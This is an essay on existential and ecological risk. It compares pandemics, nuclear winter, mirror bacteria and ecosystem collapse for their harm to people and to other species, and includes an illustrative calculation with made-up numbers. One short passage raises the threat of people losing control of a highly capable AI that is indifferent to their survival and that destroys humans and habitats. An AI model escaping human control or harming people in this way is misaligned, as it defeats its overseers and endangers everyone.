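Neither version includes a way to compare different kinds of loss. Suppose one disaster kills every person but harms no other species, while another kills half of all species but no people. An anthropocentrist will find the first much worse. An ecocentrist may be inclined to find the second worse, but she has to consider what people might have done for other living things if they had survived.

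### Dangers that threaten people, other species or both

Few real disasters would harm only people or only the rest of nature. The clearest example of a danger to people alone is a human disease. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, describes a natural pandemic as very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, because it would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. But disease can come close to wiping out the people of one region. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. Forest then grew back over much of their abandoned farmland.

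Researchers worry more about deliberately modified pathogens. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century, while another study that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites calls the chance of full extinction from this cause "extremely low". If such a disease infected only people, most wild species would survive it.

Habitat loss from farming and logging could eliminate a large share of the world's species while most people stay fed and healthy, at least for a time.

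Other dangers threaten both people and wildlife. After a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years. One team of modellers estimates that more than five billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, mostly because crops would fail. Another team expects much less smoke. Darkness that killed wheat would also kill wild grasses and the animals that eat them, and hungry survivors would hunt the animals that remained. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction directly but would leave people much less able to cope with other threats.

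Mirror bacteria could be worse for other species. These are hypothetical synthetic microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. They thought the bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and have few natural predators.

ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the worry that people might lose control of a highly capable artificial intelligence that is indifferent to their survival and alters the Earth's environment on a large scale. Such a system would probably destroy habitats as well as people, and Cascio's Class X is an extreme version of this. But a system that killed people and had no use for the rest of the planet might leave most wildlife alone. It could also remain on Earth afterwards, and whether the biosphere still had a protector would depend on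 what the system did.

An ecocentrist and someone who cares only about people both have reason to prevent a nuclear winter, even if they disagree about which of its victims matter. Their priorities conflict mainly when a danger threatens only people or only the rest of nature, or when money spent on a danger to both would do more good elsewhere.

### Is ecological collapse itself an existential risk?

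If losing enough species would kill everyone, the choice between protecting people and protecting nature would largely disappear. Kareiva, the conservation scientist who thinks nature is resilient, examined this possibility with Carranza in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse* (2018). They went through the planetary boundaries and asked which could bring about an apocalypse if crossed.

They concluded that six of the nine, including biodiversity, probably could not. They accepted that the planet might lose half its species, but species from elsewhere often replace those that disappear from a place, so the number there can stay about the same. They could not identify a mechanism by which such a loss would end civilisation. They called extinctions "ethical and spiritual losses, but perhaps not an existential risk".

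The three planetary boundaries that raised concern were climate change, fresh water and ocean acidification. All three affect food and water, with long delays between cause and harm. The London fog of 1952 killed 12,000 people and quickly led to pollution controls, but carbon dioxide does most of its damage decades after it is emitted. Warming can also cause more warming, for example when forests burn and release carbon. The problems can make each other worse too. Acidification weakens the coral and oyster reefs that protect coasts from waves, while climate change brings stronger storms and higher seas.

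Kareiva and Carranza call a risk "existential" if it could end civilisation as we know it, "either regionally or globally". This is a much lower standard than Bostrom's, since many regional civilisations have collapsed without threatening humanity. Their examples show why a disaster might be worse than anyone expected, but none comes close to killing everyone.

*Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, a blog post by the conservation group EcoResilience Initiative, considers three ways ecological damage might cause human extinction: the failure of systems people need to live, a collapse that spreads from one ecosystem to the next, and the exhaustion of a vital resource. The post calls all three extremely unlikely. It estimates how many species each ecosystem service needs, multiplies by the number of habitat types in the world, and concludes that people could survive with 5,000 to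 100,000 species, at most about 1% of the total.

This estimate assumes that the right species survive. A random set of the same size might lack species that people can't live without. EcoResilience Initiative replies that if people came to depend on so few species, they would watch over them as closely as farmers watch their crops. That may be true of bees, but it is less convincing for soil microbes that nobody has named. The post also says that the number would probably be enough for "a handful of humans", so the estimate is little help in judging whether eight billion people could live this way.

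The Netherlands, another of its examples, has kept only 28% of its natural biodiversity by one index, yet it is rich and shows no sign of ecological collapse. But a rich country can import what its own land no longer provides, and the world as a whole cannot. Britain buys 40% of its food from abroad, according to the UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026), and soy from South America makes up 18% of its animal feed.

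The post is more persuasive about chain reactions. Its writer looked for the worst documented cases of ecosystem collapse and found six, including one in which a starfish die-off allowed sea urchins to destroy a kelp forest. Neighbouring ecosystems did not collapse in any of them. But Kemp points to early findings that abrupt ecological changes often set off others. Six local cases can't rule out such chain reactions, especially if warming puts every ecosystem under stress at the same time.

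### Ecological damage as a risk factor

Kemp thinks it is misleading to ask whether ecological breakdown is an existential risk, because no single hazard is likely to kill everyone. He would rather ask how much each threat adds to the overall risk. Researchers use the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself.

He illustrates this with a story set in 2075. The world is 4°C warmer, and a military alliance starts to cool it by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying inflames international tensions, which lead to a nuclear war, and the war stops the spraying. The warming that the particles had held back then arrives within decades. The survivors face depleted fish stocks, a lack of easily reached fossil fuels and an escaped virus, and eventually the last of them dies. Humanity might have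 survived any one of these disasters alone.

Kemp's story has so many steps that it is bound to be improbable. If it has six steps and each has a one in five chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole sequence is 1 in 15,625. Kemp calls the story speculative and offers it as one of many, whose combined chance could be much higher. His historical evidence is about smaller collapses. The Maya city of Caracol, for example, had two similar droughts. It got through one with few signs of breakdown, but the other came when the city was suffering from war and inequality, and a lasting crisis followed.

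Cascio later came to a similar view. He wrote that an apocalypse probably won't be quick or final, and that it will be an environment people live in, more likely to bring misery than an end.

### How large are the risks?

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each of several causes would lead to an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020), he gave about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and a comparable chance for other extreme environmental damage. His figure for engineered pandemics is more than 30 times as high as any of these. He put the total risk from all causes at 1 in 6.

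Kemp calls Ord's use of a precise figure for the existential risk from climate change "largely baseless". He argues that Ord considered whether warming could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, which is a different question from whether it could lead to human extinction. Humans could die out even if parts of the planet remained habitable. Kemp gives no figure of his own and says nobody knows whether ecological disruption could end in extinction, though he adds that this is true of every suspected cause.

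Treating ecological damage as a risk factor could make it look much more important. Suppose severe damage to ecosystems and the climate led to more wars and weaker governments, and so raised the total existential risk this century from 16% to 17%. That increase would be ten times Ord's figure for climate change, although the damage itself would never kill everyone. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could just as well be a tenth of a percentage point.

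Estimates have also changed since 2020. In his lecture *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) said that the risk from climate change was falling, because countries had made progress on emissions and extreme warming now looked less likely. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. In his review, ÓhÉigeartaigh expects great harm from the loss of ecosystem services but finds it implausible that environmental damage would directly cause full extinction. He also cites researchers who think the worst climate outcomes remain "dangerously unexplored".

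Governments have begun to treat ecological collapse as a matter of security. A UK government assessment reports high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse, but low confidence about when. It describes a "realistic possibility" (a chance of about 40% to just under 50%) that some ecosystems, such as South East Asia's coral reefs and the northern forests of Russia and Canada, will start to collapse from 2030. Rainforests and mangroves could follow from 2050. The assessment warns of hunger, migration, pandemics and war.

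This is a reasonable worst case for planners, and ministers stressed that it was "not a prediction", according to Ares, Morter and Bolton (2026) in *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security*, a briefing for members of Parliament. The government published its 14-page assessment in January 2026 after a freedom of information request. *The Times* said it had seen a longer internal version, which warned that tensions between China, India and Pakistan might lead to nuclear war. If that account is right, the officials who wrote that version treated ecological collapse as a risk factor, much as Kemp does.

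The warning has had little visible effect on diplomacy. In September an MP asked whether the government would raise ecosystem collapse at the UN Security Council or NATO. The government accepted that ecosystem collapse can affect security but did not commit to raising it at either body, according to UK Parliament's *Environment Protection* (2026). Outside government, the Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026 lists biodiversity loss as one of five major threats, along with climate change, weapons of mass destruction, military uses of artificial intelligence and asteroids, according to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025).

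The loss of species is very unlikely to kill everyone by itself, so campaigners who say that humanity must save beetles to survive have a weak argument. Climate change is a more serious danger to people, mainly because of what it might do in combination with war and disease. We therefore have to compare the loss of species with the loss of humanity.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows what the comparison depends on. Its numbers are made up, but they are roughly in line with the recovery times that palaeontologists report. The example covers only the harm each disaster would do to the rest of life, and leaves out the value of people's own lives.

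If half of all species died out and diversity then recovered at an even rate over 10 million years, the shortfall would start at 50% and end at zero, averaging 25%. That is equivalent to losing 2.5 million years of full diversity. If life has another billion years, the loss would be 0.25% of its future.

Now suppose that people die out and every other species survives. The biosphere loses nothing at first, but it loses the chance that people would have kept it going when the Sun became too bright. If they would have had a chance *p* of adding another billion years at full diversity, the expected loss is *p* × 1 billion years. The two disasters are equally bad for the rest of life when:

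*p* × 1,000,000,000 = 2,500,000

This gives *p* = 0.25%, or 1 in 400. If the chance is higher than that, even someone who values people only as protectors of the biosphere should think human extinction is worse than losing half of all species.

To have a 1 in 400 chance of lasting a billion years, people would need about a 94% chance of surviving each 10 million years. At 90%, their chance would fall to about 1 in 38,000. By comparison, half of all species die out within two million years. But people are not a typical species, and they might act early by establishing life on other worlds. On the other hand, *p* should include only the difference that people make, so it is lower if another intelligent species might evolve and save the biosphere anyway.

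The answer also depends on how easily we can reduce the chance of each disaster. Suppose a conservation programme would lower the chance of losing half of all species by ten percentage points, and a safety programme would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points for the same money. The conservation programme would then be a hundred times as effective at preventing its disaster, so *p* would have to be 25% for the safety programme to do as much for the biosphere.

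The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Change to the example | Chance of extending the biosphere that would offset the loss of species |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.25% |
| Recovery takes 50 million years | 1.25% |
| People would add only 10 million years | 25% |
| Only the species alive today matter | No chance is high enough |
| Surviving people have a 0.5% chance of soon destroying all life | 0.75% |
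| Most wild lives are bad | None, because extending the biosphere would do harm |

For an ecocentrist, the most important of these changes is counting only the species alive today. The calculation treats a new species as a full replacement for a lost one, as Kareiva's remark about recovery does. Someone who wants to protect today's species can't accept this. Almost none of those species would still exist in a billion years, so a longer future for the biosphere wouldn't help them unless people also found a way to preserve them that long.

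To put today's species first, an ecocentrist needs a reason to care more about them than about those that have yet to evolve. Irreplaceability isn't enough, because future species would be irreplaceable too. If half of all species die out every two million years and new ones take their place, an extra billion years would produce about 350 times as many species as exist now. Perhaps we have duties to the living things we share the Earth with, or perhaps destroying a species is worse than failing to bring one about. Both ideas are plausible, and people say similar things about present and future human beings.

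If people survived, they might also destroy the biosphere. Kemp thinks it improbable that human actions could end all life but says nobody can rule it out. A 0.5% chance of destroying the biosphere would cancel the same chance of extending it, so *p* would have to be 0.75%. If destroying it were more likely than extending it, human survival would be bad for other life in this calculation. People could also do great harm without destroying the biosphere. If they kept diversity at half its natural level for 100 million years, the biosphere would lose the equivalent of 50 million years of full diversity. They would then need a 5.25% chance of extending it.

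If most wild animals have bad lives, the extra billion years would contain an enormous amount of suffering. The chance that people would add those years would then count against human survival, unless they were also likely to end that suffering. It is less clear whether losing half of all species would reduce suffering, because common animals might multiply and replace those lost.

Some people will distrust numerical comparisons in which a small chance of an event a billion years away can outweigh a mass extinction happening now. Their distrust is reasonable when nobody can say whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. But people still have to decide how much to spend on each danger, even if they refuse to use numbers.

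### Longtermism for environmental values

O'Brien argues in *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism* that longtermists should care about animals. In *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, Sivula (2025) finds merit in O'Brien's core argument but criticises parts of it, and proposes extending longtermism to ecological systems and all forms of life, not only animals that can feel. Sivula also explores which interventions might be effective on this view.

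O'Brien's premises fit ecosystems fairly well. If a forest matters for its own sake, it is hard to see why one that will stand a million years from now should matter less. The premise that people can affect the long-term future looks even easier to defend for ecosystems than for humanity, since extinction is permanent. But most species would have died out within a few million years anyway, and diversity recovers. Saving one beetle species today may greatly change which kinds of life exist in 50 million years while having little effect on how much life there is.

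Someone who accepts Sivula's extension therefore has reason to concentrate on losses whose effects don't fade. The end of all life is the clearest case. Another is the loss of a whole branch of the tree of life, so she might protect the tuatara before a species with many close relatives. She might also pay for seed banks and frozen tissue, which are cheap and could allow people to restore some species later. But these collections can't replace living populations, and they are useful only if people survive to use them.

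Decisions about other planets could also have very long-lasting effects. O'Brien proposes strict controls on carrying life to other worlds. A biocentrist and a sentientist could both support these controls, at least until people know more, but they might disagree completely about whether to lift them later.

Ord's point about moral agents suggests why this kind of longtermism makes human survival important even to someone who gives people no special weight. Such longtermism still allows the loss of present species to matter. A longtermist who valued only total diversity might accept a mass extinction as a small setback, but Sivula's wider range of values leaves room for the view that each extinction is a permanent loss.

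### Policies that serve both aims

Preventing nuclear war is the simplest example of a policy that protects both people and other species. Halting research that could lead to mirror bacteria would also protect both, as would finding and deflecting large asteroids, though a large impact is far less likely in the next century than the disasters people could cause. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024) sorts dangers by the systems they would damage and the ways they would spread, which helps to identify measures that work against several at once. One of its examples is limiting the spread of dangerous technologies.

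Cutting fossil fuel use has large benefits even if the worst climate scenarios never happen. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from burning these fuels caused about 10.2 million early deaths in 2012. He thinks most ways of reducing emissions are worth their cost once we count better health and more secure energy supplies. Emission cuts also slow warming for wildlife and, unlike reflective particles, reduce ocean acidification.

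Protecting ecosystems can help people in poor countries directly. The UK assessment describes a project in Malawi that planted more than 20 million trees and restored 42,000 hectares of damaged land. Over 500,000 people gained better access to water, more varied food and new sources of income, and the number of participants who depended on humanitarian aid fell by 60%. The assessment also supports the international target of protecting 30% of land and ocean by 2030. The benefit to human survival would depend on which areas governments choose. Land that supplies water to farms and cities matters more to people, while a remote island may have more species that live nowhere else.

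Some of the best ways to protect people do little for other species. Avin and colleagues suggest developing ways to produce food without sunlight, which could keep people alive after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. Wild animals would still starve in the dark, though well-fed people would have less reason to hunt the surviving ones. Conversely, killing the rats on an island can save a rare bird without making humanity any safer.

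A policy that serves both aims is not always the best use of money. Avin and colleagues point out that addressing several risks doesn't by itself make a measure a priority, because its cost and chance of working also matter. Separate programmes to detect new diseases early and to protect a rainforest may do more for people and wildlife than a single programme that tries to do both.
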